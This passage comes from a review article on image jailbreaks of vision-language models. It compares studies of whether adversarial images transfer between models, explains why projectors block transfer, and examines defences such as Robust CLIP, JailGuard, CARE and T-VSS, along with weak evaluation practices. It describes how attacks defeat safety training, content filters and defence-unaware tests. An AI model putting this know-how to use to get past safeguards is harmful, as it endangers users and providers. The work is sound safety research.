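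Changing the order of training eliminated the transfer. Some developers train the projector alone before training it together with the language model, while others train both together from the start. An image prepared on a VLM trained the second way did not transfer to one trained the first way, although both VLMs started from identical parts. According to the researchers, neither procedure trains the encoder. This is the most direct evidence that sharing an encoder is not enough to make two models vulnerable to the same jailbreaks.

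It is also relevant to current models such as Qwen3-VL, whose later training changed the encoder too. Another company's VLM built from the same SigLIP 2 encoder would probably differ from Qwen3-VL much more than Schaeffer's two models differed from each other.

Altered images transferred strongly only when the attacker had many models closely related to the target. The researchers collected nine closely related VLMs, chose one as the target and prepared images on one, two or all eight of the others. Transfer improved as they used more models, and with all eight the score on the target came close to the maximum. The exception was again the model whose projector had been trained separately, which resisted even the image prepared on all eight.

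This result should worry companies that adapt a popular open-weight VLM for their own product, because attackers can download the original and often dozens of other adaptations of it. It is less of a worry for a closed model with no public relatives, although Schaeffer and colleagues say they have no mathematical definition of "highly similar".

### Why the two studies might disagree

Neither group tested the other's attack, so the reason their results disagree is unknown. An obvious possibility is that the attacks had different targets. Yang and colleagues aimed their image at the encoder and projector, while Schaeffer and colleagues aimed theirs at the complete model's answer. An attack on the part that models share might well transfer better.

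But Yang and colleagues' data count against this as the main explanation. Visual-AE targets the complete model, as Schaeffer's attack does. On the five open models other than MiniGPT-4, Visual-AE succeeded in 45.5% of attempts by human vote, only eight percentage points less than the image aimed at the encoder. Schaeffer and colleagues cite a 2024 test by Chen and colleagues in which Visual-AE transferred poorly. The two groups' different results for the same attack are therefore more likely due to how they tested it.

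One such difference is who judges whether an attack succeeded. For Visual-AE on those five models, the annotators counted an average of 45.5% of attempts as successes, while the classifier Llama Guard 3 counted 23.5%. On LLaVA-1.5 alone, the figures were 85% and 30%. Gaps of this size are as large as many reported transfer effects. Yang's annotators and Claude 3 Opus had similar instructions, to decide whether an answer really served the harmful purpose, but nobody has had them mark the same answers.

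Schaeffer and colleagues give an example of how much judging can matter. Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreaking Attack against Multimodal Large Language Model*, reported image jailbreaks that transferred between open VLMs. They checked answers only for stock refusals, so an image that made the model write nonsense also counted as a success. They gave no success rates without the attack, and their results often differed by only about five points, while Schaeffer and colleagues saw scores move by ten points in either direction from randomness in a model's answers alone.

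They also checked one of Niu's published examples, in which an altered image seemed to make the model LLaVA write a false news story about a political candidate. They sent the same request with no image, and LLaVA wrote nearly the same story.

The baseline may matter even more than the judge. Schaeffer and colleagues compared altered images with an unaltered one. Yang and colleagues' table has a column for "no attack" but none for an unaltered image. If adding any image makes some of these models less likely to refuse, Yang and colleagues' test would count that as a success for the altered image, an error that Schaeffer and colleagues' baseline avoids. Running the test with an unaltered image would easily show whether this happens.

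The choice of models probably explains a smaller part. Schaeffer's collection included several VLMs that, like LLaVA-1.5, combine a CLIP encoder with the Vicuna language model. Images did not transfer to those models, but Yang's image raised the success rate on LLaVA-1.5 by 32.5 points. However, apart from MiniGPT-4, Yang's image had its largest effects on mPLUG-Owl2 and Qwen-VL-Chat, which are not Prismatic models and may have weaknesses of their own.

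The text parts of the attack can't explain the results of the image-only test, but they could have produced many of the successes in the main results. The full attack's success rate on an unseen model is therefore weak evidence of whether the image transferred.

### Wider transfer reported in 2026

More recent work has produced images that transfer better. In *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) prepared a single image on a small model, Qwen2-VL-7B. On AdvBench, a collection of requests that Schaeffer and colleagues also used, the image raised the average success rate on five other open models from 6% to 52%. On three small commercial models, the average rose only from 20% to 32%, in a test that left out the most harmful requests.

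Cui and colleagues added special wording to the requests, so they also tested that wording without the image. On a second collection, the wording alone succeeded 41% of the time on average across four of the open models, about the same as no attack, while the wording and image together succeeded 72% of the time. The image therefore accounted for most of the increase on average, but on LLaVA-1.6 the wording alone succeeded slightly more often than the combination.

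This is a counterexample to any claim that image jailbreaks cannot transfer between unrelated VLMs, and Schaeffer and colleagues had allowed that one might exist. The evidence for commercial models is still limited. A rise of 12 points on three of the cheapest models, two from 2025 and one from 2024, doesn't show that the same image would affect a leading model with a full safety stack. *FORCE* (2025), which presents another way to improve transfer, concedes that it "still falls short of a practical attack" on commercial models.

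### Images that change what a model sees

The evidence of transfer is much stronger for a different kind of attack, which slightly changes a picture's pixels to make a model misdescribe it. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prepared such images on three public CLIP encoders and tried them on ten leading commercial models. The attack succeeded in 77.1% of cases on average, including 77.2% on GPT-5.4 and 81.6% on Claude 4.6. Two earlier methods averaged 36.2% and 44.0% using the same encoders.

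*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) reports success rates of up to 93% across GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, using images prepared on an open model without querying the targets. Although 93% is the best result rather than an average, it agrees with Nie's finding that commercial models share a weakness in how they read images.

These attacks make models misdescribe images, but a model that mistakes a photograph of a dog for a market scene may still refuse a harmful request. High rates of misdescription therefore support Yang's claim about shared visual weaknesses, but don't show whether those weaknesses also defeat safety training. Misdescription attacks and jailbreaks also seem to depend on the encoder in different ways. *Mirage in the Eyes* (2025) found that images that make models describe things that aren't there transferred better between models with the same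 encoder architecture, while Schaeffer and colleagues found no such advantage for jailbreaks.

Similar encoders may also rely on different parts of a picture. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding-Driven Attack*, ranked the patches of an image by their importance to each model and compared the top fifth. They divided the number of patches in both selections by the number in either. If two models chose their patches at random, each patch would have a 4% chance of being in both selections and a 36% chance of being in at least one, so the expected overlap would be about

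0.04 / 0.36 = 0.11.

The patches highlighted by a SigLIP encoder overlapped with those of two CLIP encoders by 0.16 and 0.10, close to chance. LLaVA-1.5's patches overlapped by only 0.11 with those of a large CLIP encoder, even though its own encoder is of that type. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the patches an encoder highlights are often not those the complete model uses to answer. They found that earlier attacks aimed at encoders transferred poorly between VLMs of different designs, but Nie's later results suggest that better methods can overcome much of this limitation.

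In a safety stack, misdescription is most dangerous at the image filter, which must recognise a harmful picture to block it. Nie and colleagues report that their alterations got unsafe images past content moderation. Asking the models to reason longer was not a reliable defence and sometimes made the error worse. Yang and colleagues ran their jailbreak images through Meta's image filter, Llama Guard Vision, which did not flag them. This did not surprise them, because such filters look for openly violent or sexual pictures and the jailbreak images looked harmless.

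## Why some attacks transfer and others do not

An attack transfers only if two models respond to it in similar ways. Text jailbreaks often transfer between language models, and altered pictures have long transferred between image classifiers, which only name what a picture shows. So it is surprising that image jailbreaks have mostly failed to transfer between open VLMs. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities* (2026, first posted October 2025), Gupta and colleagues argue that the difference comes from where an attack takes effect.

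An input attack changes what the model receives, such as words or pixels, while a representation attack changes the numbers inside the model. Models trained for the same task produce similar outputs from the same inputs, so an input attack that works on one has a fair chance of working on another. But each model may arrange its internal numbers differently, and according to Gupta and colleagues, a representation attack should transfer only if the two models' arrangements are aligned.

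### Two networks with identical outputs

Gupta and colleagues prove this for a very simple network. It turns an input *x* into a representation φ(*x*), a list of *H* numbers, then multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. The list of weights, *w*, is called the readout. The output is

*f*(*x*) = *w* · φ(*x*).

A rotation *Q* turns every vector without changing lengths or the angles between vectors. To build a second network, rotate the first one's representation and readout backwards together. The output stays the same for every input:

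(*Q*<sup>−1</sup>*w*) · (*Q*<sup>−1</sup>φ(*x*)) = *w* · φ(*x*).

For example, let the representation be (3, 4) and the readout (2, 1). The output is 3 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 10. Rotating both a quarter turn clockwise changes the representation to (4, −3) and the readout to (1, −2), and the output is still 4 × 1 + (−3) × (−2) = 10.

An attacker who changes *x* gets the same result from both networks, so every input attack transfers perfectly. An attacker might instead add a vector to the representation. In the first network, the most effective direction is along the readout. Adding (2, 1) gives (5, 5) and raises the output from 10 to 15. In the second network, adding (2, 1) gives (6, −2), and the output stays at 6 + 4 = 10.

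The transfer ratio *R* is the attack's effect on the second network divided by its effect on the first:

*R* = (*w* · *Qw*) / |*w*|².

This ratio is the cosine of the angle between the readout and its rotation. A ratio of 1 means full transfer, and 0 means none, as with the quarter turn. A negative ratio means the attack pushes the second network in the direction opposite to the one intended.

If the rotation is random, *R* averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√*H*. In a space with many dimensions, two random directions are almost always close to perpendicular. Many language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters use vectors of 4,096 numbers, for which the average size of *R*, ignoring its sign, is about

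√(2 / (π × 4,096)) ≈ 0.012.

So the effect on the second network is typically about 1.2% of the effect on the first, and half the time it is in the wrong direction. The chance that |*R*| exceeds *t* is at most 2*e*<sup>−(*H* − 1)*t*²/2</sup>. For *t* = 0.1, this bound is about 2.6 × 10<sup>−9</sup>.

Real networks are not linear, and Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that these networks may differ by more than a rotation. Two networks trained on much the same data may also be better aligned than they would be by chance. The proof shows that transfer can fail almost completely between networks with identical outputs, but not how often this happens.

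### Why an image may act like a representation attack

Gupta and colleagues argue that altering an image's pixels differs from an ordinary input attack when the VLM has a projector. A text attacker can only use tokens from the language model's fixed vocabulary, while the projector can produce vectors that match no word. Because developers train their own projectors, the same change in pixels may reach two language models as shifts in nearly perpendicular directions.

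The linear proof alone does not establish this. Two VLMs that gave the same answer to every possible image would share every image jailbreak, even if they worked differently inside. So if a jailbreak image works on only one of two VLMs, they must respond differently to some altered images, even if they describe ordinary photographs alike. Such a difference is plausible, because training teaches a projector to handle ordinary pictures and puts few limits on what it does with strange ones. But experiments need to test whether training produces it.

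The contrast with text is also less clear than it looks. Developers divide text into tokens differently, and *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that language models' representations were similar only in the middle layers, with almost no similarity at the input layer. Text jailbreaks still transfer, so differences at the input layer can't be enough to prevent transfer. It probably helps an attacker more that language models understand the same words.

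### The tests on real models

Gupta and colleagues first attacked image classifiers. When they altered the image itself, an attack prepared on one classifier worked about as well on others, or slightly worse. When they instead altered a classifier's internal activations, the attack failed on the others at every layer they tried, even though the classifiers all had the same architecture.

They then tested eight language models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families by inserting vectors that correspond to no words. Attacks that worked on one model almost never worked on another. The evidence is weaker than for the classifiers, because even on the original model, success varied greatly with the random starting point.

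The result changed with 13 closely related models, all versions of one small Llama model with different amounts and kinds of further training. The attacks transferred consistently between these models, and many worked as well on a related model as on the original target.

The researchers compared these models' representations using two measures. The first, average cosine similarity, is high when two models' vectors for the same input point in nearly the same direction. It was above 0.9 for the relatives and below 0.05 for independently developed models. The second, centred kernel alignment (CKA), is high when both models place the same inputs close together and the same inputs far apart. It was above 0.99 for the relatives and ranged from about 0.4 to 0.99 for independent models.

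Some independent models scored almost as high on CKA as close relatives did, although their vectors pointed in unrelated directions and attacks did not transfer between them. In the linear model, the two example networks differ by a rotation, which leaves the relations among inputs unchanged. They would therefore have a perfect CKA of 1 and still share no representation attack along the readout. This makes CKA a poor guide to whether such an attack will transfer.

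In the same study, text jailbreaks transferred among 16 Prismatic VLMs. The researchers prepared them on eight pairs of these models and tested each on the other 14. The tests included no images, so they show that the language models inside these VLMs share weaknesses but provide no evidence about the projectors.

To examine the projectors, the researchers showed some of the VLMs 100 ordinary pictures and compared the representations at three points. Immediately after the projector, no two VLMs had similar representations. By the last layer of the language model, VLMs with the same language model had similar representations again.

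Image attacks did transfer when the researchers skipped the encoder and projector and altered the vectors that enter the language model, so that both models received exactly the same change. The experiment is good evidence that the projector is the barrier, but it is not an attack on a deployed VLM, because a picture uploaded to a chatbot has to pass through the provider's own encoder and projector.

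It also fits the two settings in which Schaeffer and colleagues found partial transfer. In one, the VLMs had identical starting parts and slightly different training data. In the other, they were versions of a single VLM at different stages of training. The projectors had a common origin in both settings.

Gupta and colleagues say that alignment is sufficient for transfer, but that other conditions may be too. They note that some earlier studies with successful transfer changed the meaning of a picture, or sought generally toxic output instead of obedience to any harmful request, and they don't know which of these differences matters. Their theory is therefore compatible with the transfer between unrelated VLMs that Cui and colleagues reported. It is also hard to refute, since any successful transfer can be attributed to some other condition.

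### Similar text models share more jailbreaks

*Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (Angell et al., 2026) studied the same question for text, with 20 open-weight models and 33 jailbreaks. A jailbreak was more likely to transfer when it was strong on the original model and when the original and target models represented harmless prompts in similar ways.

That correlation could have a common cause. Two models trained on the same data might have similar representations and also, separately, similar gaps in their safety training. To test this, the researchers trained one model to imitate another's answers to harmless questions and checked whether more jailbreaks then transferred. Transfer increased in all three pairs. In the pair with the largest change, the similarity of their representations rose from 0.28 to 0.42.

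This is better evidence than a correlation, but imitation changes more than the student's representations. The student also learns to answer like the teacher, which could make the same attacks more likely to work on both models. In addition, similarity jumped early in training and then levelled off, while transfer followed a somewhat different course. Angell and colleagues suggest that this mismatch arose because they measured similarity at a single layer, whereas a jailbreak's success depends on the whole model.

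Jailbreaks that asked the model to adopt a persona transferred far more often than those that disguised the request with a cipher. Most language models understand a request to play a character, but the ability to follow a particular cipher varies more from model to model.

Angell and colleagues also warn that weak judges exaggerate transfer by counting harmless answers as successful attacks. Schaeffer and colleagues had found the same problem in published results for images.

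The two theories need not conflict, because the two groups mean different things by similarity. Text jailbreaks are input attacks, which according to Gupta and colleagues don't need aligned representations, while Angell and colleagues find that similarity helps text jailbreaks transfer. A representation attack needs the models' vectors to point the same way, but a text jailbreak may only need both models to treat the same prompts as related, which makes them more likely to react to a new prompt in the same way.

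Later results make the link between similarity and transfer less certain. *AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues, 2026) used CKA to measure how similar text models were on harmful prompts. Within a model family, the rank correlation between similarity and transfer was +0.91, where +1 would mean that more similar pairs always had more transfer. Between families it was −0.34, so more similar pairs tended to have somewhat less transfer. Three other measures of similarity gave the same reversal. A provider could not use such a score to predict how well an attack developed on an unrelated company's model would work against its own.

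Wertheizer and colleagues nevertheless built a defence on the idea. They trained each of five models to represent harmful prompts differently from the way another, fixed model does. Attacks prepared on other models then succeeded at most 1.1% of the time. Before the defence, they had succeeded 36% of the time on Mistral, the most vulnerable model.

The training also pushed the models towards refusal, so the reduction in similarity does not explain all of the defence's success. Strongly reducing similarity alone made the models worse at answering harmless questions. The defence was less effective against an attacker with full access to the defended model. Attacks on the internal vectors of the two largest models still succeeded 40% to 88% of the time.

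### Are models becoming more alike?

The Platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, is a much broader conjecture. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) summarises it as the claim that increasingly capable models converge on a shared statistical representation of the world, despite differences in architecture, training data and type of input. If the hypothesis is right, companies could develop similar encoders, and so create a monoculture, without sharing any parts or data.

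There is much evidence that models' representations converge in some way. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls this evidence "already overwhelming", but says researchers don't agree on what the representations are converging to. The dispute is mainly about how to measure the convergence.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that model size alone can raise similarity scores. They corrected for this by comparing each score with the scores for randomly mismatched inputs. After the correction, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared, but the models still matched in which inputs they placed as neighbours. For example, two models might both place a photograph of a medicine box next to one of a pill bottle, but at different distances.

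Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the correction can remove the overall trend because of how it handles the choice of the best-matching layers. They still consider overall convergence an open question. Another reason for caution about CKA is that a high score may partly reflect a common architecture. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, untrained models scored higher on average (0.864) than trained ones (0.612).

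Gupta and colleagues suggest that convergence might one day allow a single representation attack to work on many models. The present evidence doesn't support this, because it relies on CKA and neighbour agreement, which don't change when a representation is rotated. Two models could give every input the same neighbours and still have vectors that point in unrelated directions. Convergence is a more immediate concern for input attacks that change what a picture appears to show. If encoders place the same pictures close together, a change that makes one encoder confuse two pictures may well have the same effect on another encoder.

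### A shared encoder and a shared weakness

The claim by Yang and colleagues that VLMs form a monoculture depends on three steps: many VLMs have the same or similar encoders, an altered image misleads those encoders in the same way, and the misled encoders then cause the language models to drop their safety behaviour. The overlap among open models supports the first step and the high transfer of misdescription attacks supports the second, but the third step is weak.

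If two VLMs use the same encoder, an altered image produces identical patch vectors in both. If those vectors resemble the encoder's usual representation of a market scene, both language models will probably receive input that represents a market scene, because each projector has learned to convert that representation into a form its language model can use. A jailbreak image, however, may produce vectors unlike those of any ordinary picture, and nothing in training makes the two projectors treat such vectors alike.

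This would explain why Nie and colleagues could mislead ten commercial models about what an image showed, while Schaeffer and colleagues could hardly transfer a jailbreak between open ones. Nobody has tested the explanation directly. The conflicting transfer experiments cover some of the relevant combinations:

| What the two VLMs have in common | Expected if the encoder decides | Expected if alignment after the projector decides | Result for image jailbreaks |
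|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder, language model and starting projector, trained together | Transfer | Transfer | About half the effect carried over (Schaeffer and colleagues) |
| Encoder, language model and starting projector, but one projector first trained alone | Transfer | Little or none | None (Schaeffer and colleagues) |
| Related CLIP encoders, different projectors | Some transfer | Little or none | Rises of 32.5 to 60 points, with no unaltered image for comparison (Yang and colleagues) |
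| Different encoders, similar representations after the projector | Little or none | Transfer | Apparently untested |

The second row shows that VLMs with the same encoder do not necessarily share a weakness. The third row is difficult for Gupta and colleagues to explain, because the image must have exploited something these VLMs have in common, unless an ordinary picture would have produced much of the same rise.

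A decisive test would vary the encoder separately from the alignment of representations after the projector. Researchers could build several VLMs around one language model, so that the vectors entering it are directly comparable. Some would share an encoder but have misaligned projectors, and others would have different encoders but similar representations after the projector. The researchers would then test whether a shared encoder or similar representations better predict transfer, using an unaltered image as the baseline and people as judges.

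A better comparison of projectors would need a measure that detects rotation, such as cosine similarity, and would have to include altered images as well as ordinary ones. The existing comparison used only ordinary images, and two projectors whose outputs match on those may still differ on an altered one.

In the closest existing experiment, reported in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) varied the encoder while keeping the projector and language model fixed. They altered images to make the VLM answer questions about them wrongly. Images prepared on an ordinary CLIP encoder transferred poorly to encoders trained to resist such changes, but transfer among the resistant encoders was stronger. Sharing a projector and language model was therefore not enough for these wrong-answer attacks to transfer well either. The experiment did not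 test jailbreaks.

### Common or distinct encoders

A public model closely related to a provider's whole VLM probably creates a greater risk of image jailbreaks than a shared encoder alone, because its projector and language model are also similar to the provider's. The same risk exists for text. Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) found in *One Leak Away* that jailbreaks prepared on a public model transferred best to versions fine-tuned from it.

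A provider that takes only the encoder and trains its own projector is less exposed to transferred attacks. Gupta and colleagues describe misaligned internal connections as a "natural defense" against transfer. This protection requires no extra work, but it is unintended, and nobody knows how long it will last. It does not stop text jailbreaks or attacks developed directly on the target model.

Protection against a jailbreak image requires a VLM that responds differently to that image. Rotating the vectors between the projector and the language model does not achieve this. If the provider adjusts both sides so that the VLM still works, the VLM will give the same answer as before to every image, including the jailbreak image.

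A distinct encoder may not protect against misdescription either, because encoders trained separately on similar pictures may simply learn similar things.

Hardened encoders can reduce this risk, but if many providers adopt the same kind, they may share its remaining weaknesses. Wang and colleagues found the clearest evidence of this in purifiers, which clean an image before a model reads it. Images prepared against one purifier defeated others in 80.4% of cases on average, even though the others used different methods, including filtering and compression. The researchers argue that developers should build defences with different weaknesses instead of only making each one stronger. A provider could test for shared weaknesses by preparing attacks on public defences of the same type and measuring how many get through its own.

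Angell and colleagues argue that models share some weaknesses because they have learned similar things about language and the world, and that a provider can't remove that knowledge without making its model less useful. If they are right, variety among models can only partly prevent attacks from transferring. They therefore recommend also putting safeguards outside the model, in separate classifiers that a provider can test and replace without retraining the model.

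## Defences made for image and text input, and how they were tested

A provider can defend a VLM in the image encoder, in the prompt, inside the language model, or in a separate program that checks requests and answers. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs*, sort the published VLM defences into those that change the prompt, those that evaluate the response and those that fine-tune the model. Defences of all these kinds have lowered attack success rates in published tests, but few of those tests included an attacker who knew the defence.

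### An encoder trained on altered images

The most direct protection against altered images is an encoder that they don't mislead. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, retrained CLIP's encoder on altered pictures. For each picture *x* they looked for an altered version *z*, within a fixed limit on pixel changes, that disturbed the encoder most. They then adjusted the encoder to reduce

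‖φ(*z*) − φ<sub>original</sub>(*x*)‖²,

the squared distance between the new encoder's output for the altered picture and the original encoder's output for the unaltered one. The original encoder appears in this formula because the projector and language model have learned to read its output. If the new encoder reproduces that output, a developer can put it into an existing VLM without retraining anything else. The retraining took about 0.2% of the compute needed to train CLIP.

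LLaVA-1.5 with the ordinary encoder correctly answered 74.5% of a set of general questions about pictures, but none when the attacker could change each pixel by up to 4/255 of its range. With the most heavily hardened encoder, it answered 68.3% correctly without an attack, about six points lower. The attack reduced this to 30.5%, removing more than half of the correct answers.

Schlarmann and colleagues attacked the VLM with the retrained encoder in place. This was close to a defence-aware test, because retraining the encoder adds no extra steps for an attacker to account for, but it measured wrong answers rather than jailbreaks. They also report resistance to jailbreaks, but note that jailbreak studies usually allow much larger pixel changes than they did.

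### Prompts, descriptions and varied copies

AdaShield protects a VLM only by adding a text instruction before the user's request. The instruction tells the model to check both image and text for harmful intent, refuse if it finds any and otherwise answer normally. The simpler version, AdaShield-Static, uses the same hand-written instruction for every request. *Steering Multimodal Large Language Models Decoding for Context-Aware Safety* (2025) explains that in AdaShield-Adaptive, a separate language model repeatedly rewrites that instruction using a small set of malicious examples, producing a pool of instructions for different kinds of attack. The system then picks the one that best suits each new request. According to *MTMCS-Bench* (2026), it can also skip the instruction when a request resembles none of the malicious examples, which should reduce false alarms.

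"Adaptive" describes the defence and doesn't mean that anyone tested it against an adaptive attacker. *MMJ-Bench* (2024) tested the static and adaptive versions on six open VLMs, using the fixed attacks of MM-SafetyBench, a collection of harmful requests with matching pictures. The average attack success rate fell from 22.2% to 3.5% with the static version and to 2.0% with the adaptive one. As with a system prompt, the model may not follow the defence's instruction.

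ECSO (Eyes Closed, Safety On) turns the image into text. Much of a language model's safety training uses written requests, so a VLM may refuse a written request but comply when part of it is in an image. With ECSO, the VLM first answers as usual and then judges whether its answer is harmful. If so, it describes the image in words and answers again using the description instead of the image. This needs no extra training, but it depends on the model recognising that its first answer is harmful. The model could struggle to recognise the partly harmful answers that the multi-faceted attack produces.

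JailGuard runs the same request several times with small changes to the text or image and compares the answers. Its developers expected an attack to be more fragile than an ordinary request, so that some copies would produce very different answers. The system converts each answer to a vector and measures how similar it is to every other answer. It then scales each answer's similarities to add up to 1, which gives a distribution *Q*, and compares the distributions of every two answers *i* and *j*:

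*D*(*i*, *j*) = Σ<sub>*k*</sub> *Q<sub>i</sub>*(*k*) ln[*Q<sub>i</sub>*(*k*) / *Q<sub>j</sub>*(*k*)].

JailGuard flags the request if any *D* exceeds a threshold. Suppose two answers describe a dog and have a similarity of 0.9, while a third describes a fire hydrant and has a similarity of 0.1 to each of them. The distributions are (0.50, 0.45, 0.05), (0.45, 0.50, 0.05) and (0.08, 0.08, 0.83). *D* is about 0.005 between the first two answers and 1.5 between the first and third, so the third answer is easy to identify. An attack that works on every copy would produce consistent answers and go undetected.

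A separate multimodal classifier can check inputs without relying on the VLM it protects. Meta's Llama Guard 4 reads text and images together, so it can catch a request whose text and image are harmful only when combined. LlavaGuard, which is built from a VLM, checks images against a written safety policy.

### Correcting the model's activations

Several recent defences change the numbers inside the language model while it processes a request. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Unsafe Channels in Vision-Language Models via Causal Discovery* (March 2026), Fu, Lou and colleagues present CARE, one of the more elaborate of these defences. They object that defences such as ECSO and JailGuard often need several runs per request, whereas CARE adds only one step to a normal run.

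They first looked for the layers that matter most for safety, by disabling layers and measuring how much the attack success rate rose. These were layers 16 to 18 in LLaVA-OneVision and 12 to 14 in Qwen2.5-VL. They then recorded the activations in these layers for harmful and harmless examples, keeping the eighth of the tokens most closely linked to the attack. For any direction *u* in the space of activations, they could calculate

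λ(*u*) = variance of harmful activations along *u* / variance of harmless activations along *u*.

If the variances are 9 and 1, λ is 9 and the direction is probably specific to attacks. If both are 4, λ is 1, and removing the direction would damage ordinary answers as much as harmful ones. CARE takes the 256 directions with the highest λ, subtracts each activation's components along them and adds back some of what is typical of harmless inputs. It does this separately for image and text, then combines the two corrections.

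The table gives attack success rates without and with CARE, as scored by an automated classifier. The ranges cover different limits on how much the attacker could alter the image.

| Test | LLaVA-OneVision | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|
| JailBreakV, a collection of text and image jailbreaks | 45.7% → 7.0% | 20.0% → 6.6% |
| MM-SafetyBench | 36.5% → 9.1% | 36.3% → 8.7% |
| Altered images, toxic text | 56.0–67.3% → 11.4–15.1% | 50.1–66.4% → 2.4–14.1% |
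| Altered images, jailbreaks | 63.0–67.4% → 8.5–17.4% | 69.7–75.1% → 5.5–10.7% |
| Altered images, two further attack methods | 56.2–88.6% → 4.8–12.2% | 59.4–86.5% → 3.3–14.9% |

The most striking result, a 39-point improvement for LLaVA-OneVision on JailBreakV, is also the least certain. A second table in the paper gives the model's undefended rate as 22.0%, which would reduce the improvement to 15 points. A control experiment that removed randomly chosen directions gave a rate of 23.1%. This supports the lower figure, because the same control hardly changed the model's results on the other tests. However, two weaker defences scored 25.0% and 32.8%, so if 22.0% is right, both made the model less safe. The paper doesn't explain why the two tables differ.

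CARE stopped more attacks than the other defences in most tests, though its lead was sometimes small. On JailBreakV with LLaVA-OneVision, the earlier defence SPO-VLM had already reached 10.4% (lower is better), compared with 18.5% for JailGuard.

Fu and colleagues report no test against an attacker who knew about CARE. They used several methods of altering images, including some they describe as stronger, but they don't say that they prepared any of the images with CARE switched on. CARE learned its directions from harmful examples that included JailBreakV images. The researchers excluded those images from the later test, so it used new items from a collection CARE had already learned from. The harmful examples also included adversarial samples, so it is unclear how new the altered images in the test were to CARE.

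CARE's effect on harmless requests varied by benchmark. It refused none of the questions in one standard benchmark, 1.6% in a second and 2.5% in a third, where the undefended model had refused none. On OR-Bench, a set of harmless requests that look suspicious, refusals rose from 15.1% to 21.9%. The paper calls this increase moderate, but it means nearly seven more refusals for every hundred such requests. Scores on MM-Vet, a demanding test of visual reasoning, also fell by 5.7% for Qwen2.5-VL and 3.2% for LLaVA-OneVision.

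### VALD and T-VSS

Two other defences from 2026 protect against images that mislead a model about their content. Neither paper tests jailbreaks, but both give useful information about what attackers know.

*VALD* (Kadvil, Fares and Tal, February 2026) extends JailGuard's idea. It makes ten copies of an image by cropping, blurring, compressing or masking it, and checks whether the encoder represents them all similarly. About 95% of clean images pass and go straight to the VLM. If an image fails, the VLM describes every copy, and VALD uses JailGuard's comparison to check whether the descriptions disagree. If they do, a larger language model combines them into one description, keeping what most of them mention.

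The researchers scored each description by its similarity to a correct one, where higher is better. The strongest of three attacks reduced LLaVA-1.5's score from 0.722 to 0.268, and VALD restored it to 0.716. The Robust CLIP encoder scored 0.570 against the same attack, but the attacker could alter the images several times more than that encoder was trained to withstand.

VALD flagged 4% to 7% of clean images. When 95% of the images were clean, only about 57% of the flagged ones were attacks. VALD's false alarms do less harm than those of a filter that refuses, because the user still gets an answer, but a flagged image can take 22.9 seconds instead of 1.8. With 95% clean images, the average was 3.8 seconds.

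Two of the three attacks had access to the encoder's parameters, but Kadvil and colleagues report no attack designed against the whole of VALD. The third attack provides a partial test because it was designed to survive cropping, one of the changes VALD uses. When VALD used only cropped copies, it scored 0.359 against this attack, almost the same as with no defence (0.360). The full mixture of changes raised the score to 0.673. This gain supports using the mixture, as Kadvil and colleagues argue, but the cropping result also shows that an attacker who anticipates a particular change can cancel its benefit.

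T-VSS is the only one of these three defences that its developers tested against an attacker who took the whole defence into account. *T-VSS* (Jang, Seo and colleagues, June 2026) protects CLIP when it labels pictures, rather than a VLM that writes answers. The system makes 63 varied copies of a picture and computes a vector for each of the 64 versions. It finds the few directions in which the copies differ most from the original, then looks for one shift along those directions that raises CLIP's confidence in its labels. Finally, it averages the labels, giving more weight to copies that agree with others.

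In the main tests, the attacker had full access to CLIP but was unaware of T-VSS. Across eight picture collections, accuracy under attack for one common version of CLIP, ViT-B/16, rose from 0.0% to 45.8%. Accuracy on clean pictures fell by only a point, to 60.4%. An appendix on limitations gives results for the defence-aware attacker on two of the collections:

| CLIP version and pictures | No attack | Attacker unaware of T-VSS | Attacker aware of T-VSS |
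|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, flowers | 58.8% | 54.0% | 40.1% |
| ResNet-50, textures | 38.9% | 35.5% | 26.7% |
| ViT-B/16, flowers | 65.9% | 50.6% | 4.0% |
| ViT-B/16, textures | 45.9% | 37.4% | 7.2% |

On flowers, the two versions had similar accuracy against the unaware attacker, 54.0% and 50.6%. Against the aware attacker, the ResNet-50 version kept about three-quarters of its accuracy, while the ViT-B/16 version kept less than a tenth. In the main tests, the attacker could change pixels four times as much on ViT-B/16 as on ResNet-50, which may explain part of the difference. But nobody could have predicted the size of the fall from the main results. Two other defences, R-TPT and TTP, fell even further on ViT-B/16, to between 0.0% and 2.1%.

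The main results suggest that the attack wasn't really testing the defence. With T-VSS, the ResNet-50 version labelled attacked pictures of aircraft slightly more accurately (20.3%) than clean ones (18.0%), which would be odd if the attack had been designed to defeat the defence.

Robust CLIP is another example. Jang and colleagues tested it on photographs of cars, where its accuracy fell only from 39.2% to 34.4% under attack. In an overview of CLIP defences by Fu (not the lead author of the CARE paper), the accuracy of the same method on the same kind of CLIP fell from 38.7% to 6.8%, even though the attacker could change each pixel only a quarter as much. Jang and colleagues prepared their attacks on the original CLIP. Fu doesn't specify which model the overview's attacks were prepared on, but the most likely explanation for such a large difference is that they were prepared directly on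 Robust CLIP's retrained encoder.

### A self-improving attacker against four defences

*Fully Unleashing the Multimodal Attacker* (Cui, Pang and colleagues, August 2026) tested GPT-4o behind each of four defences against an automated attacker that had improved its strategy through practice. The defences were AdaShield, Llama Guard 4, LlavaGuard and VLMGuard-R1, which rewrites the user's request before it reaches the VLM. The attacker used the 1,680 requests in MM-SafetyBench. A language model scored the answers from 1 to 5, and an attack succeeded if the answer scored at least 4 and got past the classifier, where there was one.

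The table compares the new attacker with IDEATOR, an earlier one that revises its attempts but keeps the same strategy.

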